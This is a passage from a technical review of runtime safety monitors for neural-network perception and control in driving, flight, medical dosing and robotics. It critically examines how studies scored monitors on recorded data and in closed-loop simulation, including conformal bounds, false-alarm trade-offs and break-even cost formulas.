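| Robust and adaptive control | 37 | 19.9% |

The survey's detailed list includes only 33 monitoring studies, so the figures for monitoring are slightly uncertain. The same list has 10 studies under fault tolerance, runtime assurance and Simplex designs, the category closest to fallback controllers. The abstract gives monitoring, control and probabilistic reasoning as the main strategies, which does not match the survey's counts.

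Khan and colleagues' search also shaped their results. They found 2,960 records in three databases and automatically removed 2,519, mostly because they fell outside a chosen list of publications or the years 2015 to 2026. The list consists mainly of software engineering journals and conferences, so work from robotics and machine learning could enter only through citations. In the largest database, the query also required the word "layer" or a variant of it. They describe the survey as not strictly systematic, and a single author did the initial coding for each research question. The percentages therefore describe what researchers proposed in one part of the literature, not how many cars, drones or factories run a monitor. Neither survey counts how many studies scored a predictor and its monitor as a pair.

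## Tests on recorded data

Engineers can test a predictor and its monitor on recorded runs of the system, without connecting them to it. They label what happened in each run, then feed the recorded images or measurements to the predictor and monitor as if they were arriving live. They score the outputs, which have no effect on the run. Such a test needs few resources and can be repeated exactly, so engineers can compare two monitors on identical inputs, such as the same glare at the same bend. The labels are also good, because the recording shows what happened after each forecast.

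Most of the recorded runs and images in this section come from simulators. Only those from the Donkey Car and Waymo's vehicles come from physical driving.

The scores also depend on how engineers divide the data. For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues used 22 runways for training, 5 for validation and 79 others for testing. Images of one runway are so alike that a random division would have put near-copies of the training images into the validation set. In the 2025 safety-chance study, Mao and colleagues divided their data at random and treated each example as an independent run. For the physical Donkey Car they labelled more than 10,000 images, which probably did not come from thousands of separate drives. If neighbouring frames of one drive ended up on both sides of the division, the Donkey Car scores are too good.

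### Rejecting doubtful predictions

Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of a predictor together with its monitor in *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*. They trained small networks to predict whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a fixed time from its current state. Simulators and solvers can also determine this, but often slowly. The solver took an average of about 0.9 seconds per state to label 100 states of a cruise controller, while the network and its monitor took about two milliseconds per state.

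The monitor decides which of the network's answers to reject:

1. It gives each of the two possible answers a strangeness score, which is high when the network's output for that answer is low.
2. For each answer, it computes the share of calibration examples that are at least as strange.
3. It passes both shares to a second classifier, which has learned from the network's past mistakes what a wrong answer looks like. A low share for the network's own answer, or a high share for the other one, is a sign of doubt.
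4. If the classifier puts the pair among the mistakes, the monitor rejects the answer.

Bortolussi and colleagues tested this on models of six systems, with 10,000 new states for each. The figures are averages over five rounds of training.

| System | Wrong answers per 10,000 | Wrong answers rejected | All answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 45 | 100% | 5.4% |
| Artificial pancreas | 36 | 100% | 5.0% |
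| Cruise controller | 12 | 100% | 3.6% |
| Three water tanks | 19 | 100% | 4.4% |
| Helicopter | 57 | 97.2% | 6.1% |
| Spiking neuron | 21 | 100% | 4.0% |

On average, the network gave 32 wrong answers in 10,000, and the monitor caught nearly all of them by rejecting 474 answers. Rejecting that many at random would have caught one or two errors, but 93 per cent of the answers the monitor rejected were correct.

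The artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes, is a useful case because it is neither a vehicle nor a robot. Its monitor rejected all 36 wrong predictions and 461 correct ones, so a cautious fallback would take over in one state out of twenty. The test did not measure lead time, because it counted a state as dangerous if an unsafe state was reachable before the time limit, however soon. Lead time matters for insulin because a pump that stops dosing cannot remove what it has already injected.

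Bortolussi and colleagues then used the rejections to improve the network. They drew 100,000 new states, kept those that the monitor rejected, labelled them with the simulator or solver, and retrained the network. In a single run for each system, the share of rejected answers fell from 3.5–6.8 per cent to 0.5–4.5 per cent. For the pancreas, the number of errors fell from 39 to 17 and the rejection rate from 4.2 to 1.7 per cent. Adding the same number of randomly chosen states helped much less.

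As a predictor improves, its monitor becomes harder to train and test because the predictor makes fewer errors. The cruise controller's calibration set held about 6,000 states, so at 12 errors per 10,000, only about seven errors were available to train the rejection rule. After retraining, the network made four errors on the test set and the monitor caught all four, but a monitor that catches only half of all errors would also catch all four one time in sixteen.

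Retraining can also make a monitor much worse. Bortolussi and colleagues tried a second version built on Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed values. For the water tanks, one monitor detected 96.8 per cent of errors. After they retrained it on additional random states with the old settings, it detected 52.6 per cent, and the predictor had also become worse. With new settings, detection returned to 96.5 per cent.

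All of this assumed that the system's state was known exactly. Bortolussi and colleagues left noise and incomplete observation to later work, some of which uses camera images as input.

### Three seconds of warning

A yes-or-no answer does not show how close the system is to trouble. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, therefore forecast a safety metric. For an aircraft that taxis by camera and must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, the metric is

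$$y_t = |c_t| - 5,$$

where $c_t$ is the distance from the centreline in metres. The aircraft violates the requirement when $y_t \ge 0$.

The forecaster outputs a distribution for each of the next three seconds, and the engineers choose which quantile triggers the alarm. For example, if the median forecast is 4.2 metres from the centreline and the 95th percentile is 5.3 metres, a monitor that uses the 95th percentile raises an alarm but one that uses the median does not. Sharifi and colleagues chose three seconds because a person needs at least that long to take over a vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour.

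They compared four forecasting networks on the aircraft and on a car that keeps its lane. These are results for the best one, a Temporal Fusion Transformer:

| Requirement | Quantile used | Alarms that were right | Violations predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, distance from centreline | Median | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| | 99.5th percentile | 92.4% | 100.0% |
| Aircraft, heading | Median | 80.4% | 61.8% |
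| | 99.5th percentile | 30.8% | 93.2% |
| Car, distance from lane centre | Median | 88.0% | 62.7% |
| | 99.5th percentile | 60.5% | 98.5% |

For the aircraft's heading, using the 99.5th percentile instead of the median caught 713 more violations but added 4,464 false alarms, about six for each extra violation.

The results for the centreline look far better than those for heading, partly because centreline violations were far more common. The misses and detection rates imply roughly 49,000 centreline violations in the test data and about 2,300 heading violations. An aircraft in ordinary use should leave the centreline much less often than the simulated one did, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The results also count time steps rather than excursions. A long excursion is easy to forecast once it has begun and can add many correct predictions, although only the first is useful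 as a warning.

The number of false alarms depended heavily on the forecaster's design. One of the four networks, DeepAR, forecasts one second and feeds the result back in to forecast the next. At the 99.5th percentile for the centreline, it raised almost 20,000 false alarms, against about 4,000 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which forecasts all three seconds together. Sharifi and colleagues suspect that the feedback makes errors accumulate. Their monitor needs the recent true distance from the centreline, which for the aircraft comes from GPS, but it does not need access to the inside of the camera network.

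### Chances of safety from camera images

Mao and colleagues used predictors that receive only past images and the controller's commands, with no such second source. They tested these predictors on three systems. A simulated racing car counts as safe while it is on the track surface, a simulated cart that balances a pole (the cart pole) while the pole leans by at most 6 degrees, and the physical Donkey Car while it stays in the right-hand lane.

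Mao and colleagues compared monolithic predictors, which predict a label directly from images, with composite predictors, which forecast future images and then classify them. They expected monolithic predictors to do well at short horizons and composite ones at long horizons, because a composite predictor has to learn how the scene evolves. The table gives results for the best of four networks of each design, with "safe" as the positive class for F1.

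| System | Frames ahead | F1, monolithic | F1, composite | Unsafe cases labelled safe, monolithic | Unsafe cases labelled safe, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.04 | 94.55 | 25% | 17% |
| | 120 | 80.89 | 89.35 | 35% | 24% |
| | 180 | 75.09 | 79.03 | 43% | 34% |
| Cart pole | 10 | 99.65 | 99.65 | 5% | 3% |
| | 20 | 94.45 | 99.11 | 22% | 17% |
| | 30 | 95.21 | 95.21 | 34% | 28% |
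| Donkey Car | 30 | 88.99 | 88.18 | 25% | 29% |
| | 60 | 83.73 | 83.73 | 31% | 27% |
| | 90 | 77.18 | 77.18 | 39% | 37% |

The composite design clearly has the better F1 scores on the racing car, but at the longest horizon it only ties on the other two systems, so the F1 scores support the expectation in one case out of three. Different networks have the same Donkey Car scores to two decimal places at two horizons, which is odd and may be a copying error. Composite predictors miss fewer unsafe cases in all but one row, but at the longest horizons the best of them still labelled between 28 and 37 per cent of unsafe cases as safe. The best F1 score and the lowest miss rate in a row often belong to different networks.

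The plain composite transformer had a lower F1 than the composite LSTM, an older recurrent network, in seven of the nine comparisons. Mao and colleagues credit much of the improvement to attention, the mechanism in transformers that lets every time step draw on every other, but these scores make that doubtful. The transformer that did well on the racing car also compresses each image into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, so the codes may matter more than the attention.

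#### Recalibration

The predicted labels are unreliable far ahead, so Mao and colleagues also converted the networks' outputs into probabilities of safety. The raw softmax values needed correction, partly because the networks had trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, which does not match actual driving. Mao and colleagues tried seven standard corrections on separate data and kept the one with the lowest calibration error. For the racing car, this was isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with a value from a rising step function fitted to the observed outcomes.

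Correction reduced the expected calibration error of the monolithic image network on the Donkey Car at 90 frames from 0.280 to 0.075. On the racing car, calibration errors below 0.01 were common after correction. The composite LSTM had a calibration error of 0.0007 on the racing car at 180 frames, but its Brier score was 0.264, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 per cent would have scored. If both figures are right, the forecasts within each bin must have varied with little relation to the outcomes.

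#### What the conformal bound is relative to

Conformal prediction normally bounds an error that engineers can observe. The true chance of safety in one situation is not observable, because each situation occurs once and ends either safely or not. Mao and colleagues therefore work with groups:

1. They sort stored cases by predicted chance and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. From one bin they draw $N$ cases at random, with replacement, and repeat this $M$ times.
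3. For each draw $i$ they compute the average predicted chance $q_i$, the share of cases that were safe $p_i$, and the gap $\delta_i = |q_i - p_i|$.
4. The bound $c$ for the bin is the gap with rank $\lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted failure probability.

A new forecast $g$ that falls into the bin gets the interval from $g - c$ to $g + c$. The theorem guarantees that the gap in one more draw from the same bin is at most $c$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee concerns averages over the stored cases. Engineers can make $M$ as large as they like, so the guarantee doesn't show whether the bin held enough cases to represent conditions on the road.

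The interval also might not contain the chance of safety for any particular situation. Suppose a bin has an average forecast of 80 per cent and 70 per cent of its cases were safe. With large draws the bound is about 10 points, so the interval runs from 70 to 90 per cent. If half of the bin's situations have a 95 per cent chance of safety and the other half have a 45 per cent chance, the interval contains neither value.

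Within these limits, the bound met its target of 95 per cent. It held for 96.2 per cent of the test gaps on the racing car, 96.1 per cent on the cart pole and 98.5 per cent on the Donkey Car. The average bound was 9, 4 and 6 percentage points respectively.

#### Adapting to distorted forecasts

To help a composite predictor's classifier cope with distorted forecast images, Mao and colleagues adjust it for each image, without labels. They make several altered copies $a_1(y), \dots, a_B(y)$ of a forecast image $y$, for instance by rotating it or changing its contrast, and average the classifier's outputs $V$:

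$$\bar p(s \mid y) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} V(s \mid a_i(y)), \qquad s \in \{\text{safe}, \text{unsafe}\}.$$

The method then changes the classifier's weights by one small step that lowers the entropy $-\sum_s \bar p \log \bar p$. Entropy is low when the classifier confidently gives the same answer for every copy, so the step makes it less sensitive to blur and odd colours.

On 500 strongly distorted racing-car images, the share of unsafe images labelled safe fell from 53 to 7 per cent. It fell from 18 to 9 per cent on the Donkey Car and from 22 to 17 per cent on the cart pole. On normal images, F1 fell by at most 2.4 points. However, the method rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right, and it does not change the forecast itself. If the forecast image shows the car on the track but the real car leaves the track, even a perfect classifier gives the wrong prediction.

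Mao and colleagues rely on the conformal intervals to widen for runs unlike those in training. But the width depends only on the bin a forecast falls into, so a confident but wrong forecast in the dark gets the same interval as a confident, correct one in daylight.

### Coverage on stored flights and drives

The conformal checks on temporal-logic formulas are an earlier case of testing a theorem directly on recorded runs. On the simulated F-16, a network forecast altitude from past altitudes alone, and the aircraft had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. The direct method's bound, set for 95 per cent, held in 96 of 100 test flights. On a simulated car in a long left turn, it held in 95, 95, 98 and 92 of 100 drives for the four combinations of two controllers and two requirements. The lowest figure is consistent with 95 per cent coverage, since a method with that true coverage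 scores 92 or less about one time in eight.

A second count included every run that either met its requirement or did not get clearance from the monitor. These made up 98% to 100% of runs, but this count was less informative because a monitor that never gave clearance would score 100%.

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) counted the clearances as well, using real driving data from Waymo. Their monitor receives small overhead views drawn from the recordings and checks whether a rule has held up to the present moment. It has to infer distances and speeds from pixels, but it makes no forecasts. A single round of training covers many rules.

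Hoxha and colleagues compared two versions. The first estimates the current safety margins, stores them, and adds an error allowance to each before finding the worst value over the past few steps. The second estimates the worst value directly and adds one allowance. The first version's allowance must cover the largest of many errors, so it grows with the length of the rule. For a rule about clearance in front of the car over the last 1.6 seconds, which held at practically every step, the first version confirmed that the rule held at 74 per cent of steps and the second at 86 per cent.

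Coverage stayed above the 90 per cent target for every rule, but the number of confirmations varied widely. One rule actually held at 62 per cent of time steps, and the better version confirmed it at 33 per cent. A combination of three rules held at 34 per cent and was confirmed at 2.6 per cent.

Adequate coverage also hid a serious weakness. The better version gave clearance at 32 per cent of the steps where the car was breaking another rule. This hardly affected the average, because the rule held at 96 per cent of steps. Overall, the version gave clearance at 85 per cent of steps, and 98.5 per cent of those clearances were right. Hoxha and colleagues could remove these mistaken clearances by requiring the bound to hold throughout each 8.8-second scene, but clearances then fell to 52 per cent of steps.

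The method assumes that the calibration and test data are alike. Here, both sets of scenes are random samples from the same part of the data set, so the coverage result confirms that the method works when this assumption holds. A test on a city or season missing from the calibration set would show how much the assumption matters.

### Three monitors on clean and damaged images

Dario and colleagues examined what happens when the inputs change. Their network draws a box around the runway, and they counted an image as an error if any box was missing, extra or too far from the true outline. By this strict standard, the residual hazard without monitors was 0.202. The first monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach. The second compares brightness, saturation, edge content and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) with the training images. The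 third checks whether the network's internal values lie in ranges typical of correct detections.

The three together reject about half of the images that cause errors. The last column of the table shows the gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
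| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Only the monitor of internal values clearly beats random rejection. The other two beat it by about ten and five images out of 2,212. Adding the image-property monitor to the other two raises the gain from 0.074 to 0.097, exactly the increase expected from rejecting the same number of the remaining images at random. Much of the apparent complementarity on these clean images therefore comes from rejecting more images, though Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement each other.

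They then damaged the test images in five ways, at three strengths each. The position monitor cannot notice this, because the aircraft's position data stay the same. Here are four of the fifteen cases:

| Damage | Hazard without monitor | Image properties: gain | Image properties: cost | Internal values: gain | Internal values: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
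| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Strong brightness | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Strong noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

Under strong brightness and strong noise, the image-property monitor left no residual hazard. Its gain and cost add up to 1, so it rejected every image, and the aircraft would have had no runway detection. That may be the right response when the network errs on 82 per cent of images. But the monitor also rejected nearly every image under the lightest noise, where the network was still right on 68 per cent. It largely failed to detect medium frosted blur and caught fewer errors there than random rejection would have.

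The monitor of internal values was the best on clean images, where it caught 20 per cent of the errors, but under strong noise it caught 6 per cent, again fewer than with random rejection. It uses values from the same network that the noise disrupts, so the predictor and monitor fail together. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out damaged images first and using the internal values only on the rest. They also judge that the monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

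### After the first alarm

A recording accurately shows what the system would have done up to the first alarm. After that, a car with a working monitor would have braked, so the later frames don't show what would have happened. Engineers can still measure the lead time of the first alarm. But the emergency-braking test by Guerin and colleagues showed that they cannot simply add up later alarms to find how much driving time would be lost because of the monitor.

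Human intervention can make correct alarms look false in recorded data. If a safety driver brakes in time to prevent a collision, the recording shows none, so an alarm one second earlier looks false. Engineers who tune a monitor to avoid such alarms would be training it not to warn of imminent collisions.

Recordings of ordinary operation also contain few failures. The 567 Waymo test scenes, for example, total 83 minutes of driving. If a monitor gives timely warning of all 60 failures in a collection of recordings, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than about one in twenty failures of the same kind. Simulated recordings can supply thousands of failures, but the engineers choose the proportions.

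Bad results on recorded data are more conclusive than good ones. If a monitor raises no alarm before a car leaves the track, it has failed on that run, whatever the fallback controller might have done. A timely alarm only gives the fallback controller time to act, and the outcome still depends on how the car responds.

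## Tests in closed-loop simulation

Engineers can make a simulated car leave the track as often as they like, count the failures exactly, and rerun the last few seconds before each one with the brakes applied.

Some studies use simulators only to produce failures. The system runs until it fails, the monitor's alarms have no effect on it, and the researchers count the alarms afterwards. In other studies, an alarm triggers a response, such as braking or restarting the task.

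### Alarms that change nothing

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tests whether uncertainty estimates can warn that a simulated car is about to leave the road. The car drives at 30 miles per hour, and a neural network steers it from camera images. The test set contained 265 failures. Some happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness with a network trained only on sunny images, and others happened in sunshine with networks that were deliberately made faulty.

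Grewal and colleagues compared four kinds of score. Ensembles and dropout measure the scatter among several outputs for the same image. Of two earlier monitors, SelfOracle uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error and ThirdEye uses attention maps, which show the parts of an image that influence the steering. For each method, the researchers fitted a distribution to the scores from normal sunny driving and set the alarm threshold at a high percentile of that distribution.

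The table gives precision $P$ (the share of alarms that were right), recall $R$ (the share of failures caught) and $F_3 = 10PR/(9P+R)$, which gives recall much more weight than precision. All figures are percentages, averaged over the groups of failures.

| Method | 1 second before failure | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 99 | 89 / 84 / 84 |
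| Ensemble of 5 networks | 81 / 100 / 96 | 81 / 97 / 93 | 71 / 84 / 80 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 39 / 98 / 81 | 38 / 95 / 79 | 34 / 83 / 69 |
| SelfOracle | 67 / 94 / 89 | 60 / 79 / 75 | 53 / 64 / 61 |
| ThirdEye | 25 / 93 / 69 | 25 / 89 / 66 | 24 / 82 / 62 |

The ensembles did best, and the small one needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image. ThirdEye had a respectable $F_3$ even though three quarters of its alarms were false. SelfOracle's average $F_3$ combines very different results, 92 in extreme weather and 57 for the faulty networks, where the camera images looked ordinary until the car went off course.

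These results are probably too favourable. Grewal and colleagues tried five alarm thresholds and reported the best one for each method, whereas engineers have to fix a threshold before they see the failures. They also picked the best three of 63 dropout configurations and the best three of 30 ensembles. The paper describes false alarms in one place as alarms during sunny driving and in another as alarms in abnormal conditions, so it isn't clear which ones count. If only alarms during sunny driving count, a monitor isn't penalised for alarms in harmless rain.

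The failures also came from existing simulations, in which networks from earlier studies did the steering. The ensembles and dropout networks were new, so the spread of their predictions apparently reflected how unfamiliar the images were to those networks, rather than how uncertain the steering network was.

The alarms in this study did not trigger any action, and Grewal and colleagues left the response to future work. Earlier work in the same simulator suggests that three seconds is enough time to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour.

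*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) fixes the threshold in advance and attaches a guarantee to it. Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers know only roughly, so the pilots need a signal for when to abort. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. The monitor raises an alarm if this prediction is more like those made just before earlier failures than those made during safe flights.

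Conformal calibration sets how close the resemblance must be, using only the 50 simulated flights that became unsafe, so its guarantee covers only flights that become unsafe. The monitor misses on average at most a chosen share of them, and with 50 flights that share cannot be set below 1/51, or about 2 per cent. In tests with ten separate calibration sets, the measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, avoided needless alarms at least as well. The simulation did not include the pilot's response, and a pilot who takes half a second to react would miss the deadline by a quarter of a second.

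A monitor that learns from simulated runs also has little data on situations that seldom occur in them. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a hidden Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in, the probabilities of moving between them, and what the sensors may show in each. The method learns an interval for each probability of moving between states instead of a single number, and the intervals for moves out of a state stay wide if the runs seldom visited it. The monitor reports the highest risk that the intervals allow. If they contain the true probabilities, the reported risk is never lower than the risk computed from the exact model.

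In a simulation of two robots that might collide, a model with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, while the interval model did so for almost none. But the method requires engineers to list the relevant states in advance, and it worked poorly with large models. For an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, it worked with 1,170 states. With 10,760 states, every learned monitor's output was far from the exact risk, and with 21,520 states, learning did not finish within 12 hours.

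*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) uses the simulator to search for a monitor's mistakes. The monitor reads internal signals of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and estimates whether a collision will follow within three seconds. *EvoEye* varies traffic scenarios in which the monitor was wrong, then trains the monitor on the results. With the alarm threshold set to target false alarms in 5 per cent of safe frames, recall rose from 47.0 to 53.9 per cent when other cars cut in on a highway, and from 76.3 to 77.6 per cent at an intersection. Adding randomly chosen scenarios instead gave 51.2 and 74.5 per cent, so more than half of the highway gain came from having more data.

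Even after the search, about three quarters of the flagged highway frames were false alarms. Before the search, the average lead time for the collisions that the monitor detected was 2.3 seconds on the highway and 2.5 seconds at the intersection. Cheng and colleagues note that a three-second horizon does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

### Replaying a failure with another response

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis et al., 2026) measures the value of an alarm by comparing what the robot could do next. It studies two networks, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The arm has 220 time steps to complete its task. Of 1,562 ordinary runs, 262 failed, all because time ran out.

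The method works as follows:

1. During an ordinary run, save the complete state of the simulator and the network every eight or ten steps.
2. Restore a saved state and choose a response. The network may simply continue, or the arm may first carry out a scripted recovery, in which it freezes, releases what it may be holding and retracts.
3. Run the task to its end at least four times from that state, with small random disturbances to the arm's movements, and 16 times if the result is close.
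4. Estimate the probability that the task succeeds in the remaining time.

This produced 128,340 branches. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues checked the restoring step by replaying 3,000 saved states, and every replay reproduced the recorded arm movements exactly.

From the branches they compute a recoverability horizon, the last saved moment at which at least one available response still has a good enough chance. If $Q(s_t, a)$ is the probability of success after response $a$ in state $s_t$, the horizon is

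$$H = \max\Big\{t : \max_{a} Q(s_t, a) \ge \tau\Big\},$$

where $\tau$ is usually 0.5. If a failed run has its horizon at step 48, an alarm at step 40 leaves time for a rescue, while one at step 60 comes too late for the responses on offer. Some failures have no horizon, because no saved state gave an even chance of success.

The number of recoverable failures depended heavily on the response:

| Network | Failures | Recoverable if it continues | Recoverable with the script |
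|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, the script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures and moved the median horizon from step 44 to 64. For the weakened versions, the script did harm because continuing was often the better choice. In 8 of 20 failures that the researchers sampled more heavily, waiting longer did not always lower the script's chance of success.

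### The break-even false-alarm rate

A robot can also respond to an alarm by stopping and restarting the task. This is worthwhile only if the alarms are right often enough. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues penalize both resets and time, and the time of a typical successful run counts as a tenth of a reset. After a reset, the robot makes a new attempt, which may also fail.

Let $p$ be the share of attempts that fail, $d$ the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and $c$ the cost of one time step. A failed run lasts $T_f$ steps, and the alarm comes at step $t_d$ on average. A correct alarm saves only time, because the robot needs a reset and a new attempt whether it stops early or runs out of time. The average saving per attempt is therefore

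$$p\,d\,c\,(T_f - t_d).$$

A false alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded. The robot then has to pay for a reset and for completing the task from a fresh start, which costs $C$ on average without a monitor. It saves only the time that the interrupted run would still have taken. If $f$ is the false-alarm rate, $t_{fa}$ the average step of a false alarm and $T_s$ the average length that the interrupted runs would have had, the average loss per attempt is

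$$(1-p)\,f\,\big[1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_{fa})\big].$$

The two amounts are equal at the break-even false-alarm rate

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_{fa})}.$$

Everything in the formula comes from ordinary logs and the chosen prices, so engineers can use it without running any branches. Here is the worksheet for a monitor that counts how long the arm has gone without making progress:

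| Quantity | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that fail, $p$ | 0.1372 | 0.1143 |
| Length of a failed run, $T_f$ | 220 | 220 |
| Length of successful runs with a false alarm, $T_s$ | 116.00 | 128.87 |
| Median length of all successful runs | 97 | 112 |
| Cost of a run of median length, in resets | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost of completing the task without a monitor, $C$ | 0.2972 | 0.2551 |
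| Share of failures with an alarm, $d$ | 0.879 | 0.519 |
| Average alarm step in failed runs, $t_d$ | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| Average step of a false alarm, $t_{fa}$ | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| **Affordable false-alarm rate, $f^*$** | **1.01%** | **0.45%** |
| **Actual false-alarm rate, $f$** | **7.25%** | **7.04%** |

In 1,000 attempts, OpenVLA-OFT fails about 137 times. The monitor stops about 121 of these failing runs, an average of 87 steps early, which saves as much time as 11 resets take. It also interrupts about 63 of the 863 runs that would have succeeded. Each of these interruptions wastes the equivalent of 1.24 resets, or 78 in total. Using the monitor increases the time needed per completed task by the equivalent of 0.0835 resets, or 28 per cent.

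Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8 to 3.3 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4 per cent for $\pi_{0.5}$. The weight given to time makes little difference to whether the actual monitor helps. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted the time of a typical successful run as half a reset instead of a tenth, the monitor still added 0.0551 resets per completed task for OpenVLA-OFT.

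### Good scores and poor interventions

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then checked whether the usual scores would have revealed this to engineers. Besides the progress monitor, they tested one that measures how jerky the arm's commands are, one that measures disagreement among repeated outputs of $\pi_{0.5}$, and two small networks that take OpenVLA-OFT's internal values as input. Across several sets of runs, they had 15 combinations of monitor and test set.

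They applied five detection and timing metrics to each combination. The monitors passed in 61 of 75 verdicts, where passing means that the 95 per cent confidence interval lay entirely on the good side of a reference value. On intervention value, measured against never intervening, the monitors passed in 0 of 15. A decoy monitor that knew the true outcomes passed this last test on all four of its sets, so the test can be passed. The 75 verdicts overlap heavily, so they shouldn't be treated as independent tests.

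Compared with random alarms at the same rate, 5 of the 15 passed on intervention value. But this comparison is too easy, because a deliberately reversed version of the progress monitor also beat random alarms on all four sets. A clock that stopped every OpenVLA-OFT run still going at step 168 added 0.0038 resets per completed task, far fewer than the progress monitor added.

Many alarms came too late. In OpenVLA-OFT's failed runs, the progress monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average, while the median horizon was step 44 if the network continued and step 64 with the script. When the network continued, every real monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible. This partly reflects how early the horizon often comes, since random alarms were also too late in about 73 per cent of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures.

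The thresholds also did not carry over to new runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set each one to give a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on validation data. On new runs, one of the networks that took internal values as input raised false alarms in 26.5 per cent of successful runs, although it ranked failures well. It added almost half a reset per completed task.

The detection scores partly reflected episode length, which a monitor cannot know while a run is still in progress. Every failure lasted 220 steps, and successful runs usually ended much sooner, so a score that only counted steps separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The progress monitor scored 0.979 on complete runs but only 0.637 when the researchers restricted it to the early part of each task.

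The added cost was 3 to 13 times lower when an alarm triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset. On the two main test sets, however, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. Choosing thresholds to minimise cost did not change this, and five of eight configurations then produced no alarms on new runs.

A monitor did help in some cases where failures were common. For the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the networks that read internal values reduced the resets per completed task in three of six tests. The largest reduction was 0.0431, in a test where 34 per cent of attempts failed. At that failure rate, the factor $p/(1-p)$ in the formula is 0.52, compared with 0.16 on the main OpenVLA-OFT tasks, so a monitor can raise about three times as many false alarms and still reduce resets, if the other terms in the formula stay similar.

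These results cover two control networks, one recovery script and a few monitors, all in simulation. The altered tasks are variants of only ten basic tasks, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow. The penalties are also assumptions. A failed run takes up time and requires a reset, but the robot never breaks anything.

### When a failure costs far more than a stop

Damage is easy to add to the formula. Suppose each failure that runs its course causes damage worth $D$ resets, and a correct alarm prevents a share $r$ of that damage. A correct alarm then saves an additional $rD$. A false alarm also becomes more expensive, because the new attempt may fail and cause damage. On average there are $p/(1-p)$ failures before a success, so the break-even rate becomes

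$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,\big[c\,(T_f - t_d) + rD\big]}{1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_{fa}) + \frac{p}{1-p}\,D}.$$

With the other OpenVLA-OFT figures from the worksheet, the affordable false-alarm rates are:

| Damage per failure, in resets | Alarm prevents all of it | Half of it | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 25.1% | 5.4% |
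| 100 | 81.6% | 40.8% | 8.2% |

The progress monitor interrupted 7.25 per cent of successful runs. If its alarms prevented all the damage, it would be worth using once a failure caused damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets. For $\pi_{0.5}$ the threshold is about 1.4 resets. The conclusion that these monitors are not worth using therefore holds only if failures are nearly harmless. As $D$ grows, the highest acceptable rate of interruption approaches $dr$, so when damage outweighs everything else, a monitor is worth using if the share of damage it prevents exceeds the share of successful runs it interrupts.

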